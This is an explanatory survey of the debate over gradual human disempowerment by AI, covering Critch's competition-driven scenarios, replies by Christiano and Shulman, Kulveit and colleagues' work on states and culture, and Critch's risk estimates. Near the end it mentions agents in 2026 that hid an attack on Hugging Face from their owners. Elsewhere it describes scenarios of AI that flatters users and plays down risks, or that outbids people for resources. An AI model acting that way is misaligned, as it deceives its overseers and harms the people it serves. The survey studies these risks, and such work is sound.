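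Someone who saves half her income becomes 105 times richer even though her share almost disappears. She can buy far more of anything that factories make. But if the price of land rises 10,000-fold along with the economy, she can afford only about 1% as much land as before. The danger of a shrinking share therefore depends on whether people need things that are in fixed supply.

Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move more than this from savers to spenders. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or theft, which can take away wealth much faster than a difference in savings can.

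Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but he was worried about the early years. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, and a group within one starts to put efficiency first. The change is too subtle for anyone to negotiate over, but it makes that culture more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. In time, the efficient groups dominate both cultures. He thought these groups would also cooperate easily with each other because their aims are so simple.

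Christiano asked why the companies would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose money and the market would select against it. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but this doesn't explain why their owners would suffer. That seems to be the weakest point in his case. His argument also requires the advantage of neglecting human values to be large, at least for a while, and he didn't estimate its size. The doubts about whether companies have to be efficient at all make the lack of an estimate more serious.

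### Could a few governments stop it?

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that governments would intervene. He put the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion of a $130 trillion world economy and China at more than $14 trillion, together over two fifths of the total. AI and computing are even more concentrated in these countries. Their governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction.

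Shulman reasoned that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders that the race was going to kill them personally. He therefore expected them to act as they have on nuclear war, which they have avoided, rather than as they have on climate change, which mostly harms other people. He allowed that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though they probably wouldn't.

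Another commenter replied with a new version of the Flash War in which the AI systems want to help their leaders but are bad at judging conflict. They recommend threats that trigger automatic retaliation, sincerely believing that this is safe. The leaders agree, and when a conflict begins, it moves too fast for them to intervene. Shulman thought that an AI good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a risk. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system outperform them at many other tasks and wrongly assume that it was better at this one too, just as leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past.

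Recent evidence gives the commenter some support. In *Worse Together*, teams of agents running on a very capable model still shared a scarce computing budget badly, so skill at other work doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining. Shulman can point to past agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. The White House accord of 2026 is less encouraging because it put no limit on speed, but it isn't a fair test of his argument, which assumes that advisers are much better than today's and that nobody in government still doubts the danger.

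### States and culture as well as markets

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument beyond companies. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. They think the second reason matters more than we notice, because nobody has ever seen these systems stop needing people.

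About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of total spending. If AI does the work, people no longer earn wages to spend, and producers have less reason to care what they want.

A government needs citizens to pay taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect everywhere. Human police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while automated ones might not.

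The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always depended on living people to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to keep the others in check can simply move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government, which no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. In RAAP terms, there are several control loops, so reducing competition between companies may not be enough while states still compete.

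The process might start before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the drift away from those values begins while humans still have jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The person in the savings example who is 105 times richer but can hardly afford land is on the border between the two.

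*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes part of this. As an AI stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. If it also doesn't care about them, they keep what they need only as long as its remaining dependence plus the losses from a conflict exceed the share they need. This partly answers Christiano, because even if people's needs take few resources to meet, somebody must be willing to provide them. But the model assumes that the AI wants the resources people have, whereas an AI that served its owners well would be willing to provide what people need.

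### Who would be left in charge?

The most detailed criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is an online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The essay accepts that wages may disappear but points out that income from capital would still go to its human owners. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition among their many copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The likely result is a small group of extremely powerful owners and officials, with AI working for them.

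The essay then asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose their own power, since they are few enough to negotiate with one another and honest AI could warn them. Its author guesses that if technical alignment is solved, scenarios in which everybody loses power are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

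This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. But the difference might not matter much to the billions of people outside the small group. The mutualism model also applies to them if we replace the AI with the people who control it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't do that once nobody needed workers.

Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. An AI that works for a government must serve either the institution, in which case officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, or a particular leader, which would make that leader something like a dictator. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power slowly and unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.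 If that is the right comparison, losing control to AI would look more like a traditional takeover.

The essay also makes its own strongest case that gradual disempowerment could happen. In this scenario, about twenty AI developers compete across several groups of countries, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. People come to think it is fine, even admirable, for AI systems to pursue projects of their own. The scenario requires AI that doesn't seek power but isn't quite honest. The author doubts that AI would stay that way, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years and would probably either solve it or turn out to be much more badly misaligned.

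Jedlička (2026) offers a sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people who fear for their jobs or rights would organise, and the expectation of powerful AI might cause serious conflict before it arrived. Jedlička is right that any forecast should allow for resistance, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss why it might fail. Resistance could also backfire if a frightened government responded to unrest by automating its police.

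Other writers have more confidence in existing institutions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Even if they can, that may not be enough, because Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but have less and less influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone isn't enough, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying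 the plane. By this standard, a company's ability to stop using AI matters more than the fact that AI writes 90% of its code.

### Critch's own estimates

Critch has put numbers on these outcomes several times. They are personal judgements, and the definitions changed from year to year.

| Year | Extinction through competition or gradual loss of control | Extinction or takeover by an AI system out of control | Survival | Period |
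|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | At least 10% | At most about 3% | Not given | This century |
| 2023 | About 50% | 15–25% | About 20% | 50 years |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% | 15% | To about 2050 |

In 2021 he said his estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years. The rise since then is hard to interpret, because "at least 10%" is compatible with 50%. But his estimate for a single out-of-control AI system clearly rose. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he attributed part of the increase to Microsoft's recent behaviour, which he considered reckless.

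He also wrote in 2023 that humanity had less than a 10% chance of surviving without a major international effort to regulate AI. Since he put the overall chance of survival at about 20%, he must have thought such an effort had at least an 11% chance of happening, even if it would guarantee survival.

By 2024 he was calling the gradual path "industrial dehumanization". He expected most of the risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His explanation had also changed. He now expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, and thought that competition would make this minority more powerful. Obedient AI would not protect humanity, because it would obey this minority too. To counter this, he wanted to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, and he co-founded a healthcare company.

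This version is less agent-agnostic than the Production Web. If the outcome depends on a minority with unusual aims, it matters a lot whether those people run the leading companies, and a board or government could try to keep them out.

### Where the disagreement lies

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested in 2021 that the Production Web story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either problem. Critch agreed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment fails badly enough, and a 50% chance that companies and governments then fail to coordinate. The chance of both is 20%, and halving either number reduces it to 10%. On this view, Christiano and Critch disagreed mainly about which number is easier to reduce.

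Critch's 2023 estimate is hard to reconcile with this. He gave about a 50% chance of extinction after developers had built AI systems that obey their creators and users, which is close to what Christiano means by intent alignment. Critch may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something weaker by obedience than Christiano would accept as intent alignment.

Three facts would help most to settle whether humans lose control. The first is how much a company gains by neglecting what people want. Anthropic's figures suggest a large advantage from using AI to write code, but Critch's argument depends on the extra advantage from no longer checking what the AI does. If that extra advantage is 1% a year, as in the first row of the earlier table on cautious and fast companies, governments have decades to respond, but at 25% they have only a few years.

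The quality of alignment matters because Christiano and Shulman both assume that AI will tell its owners the truth. Some agents in 2026 didn't, including the OpenAI agents that hid their attack on Hugging Face. If developers can't fix this, Christiano's and Shulman's reassuring arguments fail, and Critch's conclusion no longer depends on his more contested claims about competition.

Finally, the outcome depends partly on whether rivals can make a bargain and check that others keep it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called in mid-2026 for a way to pause AI development worldwide that each side could verify. Nobody had built one by December. The boards in Critch's story would have needed something similar.
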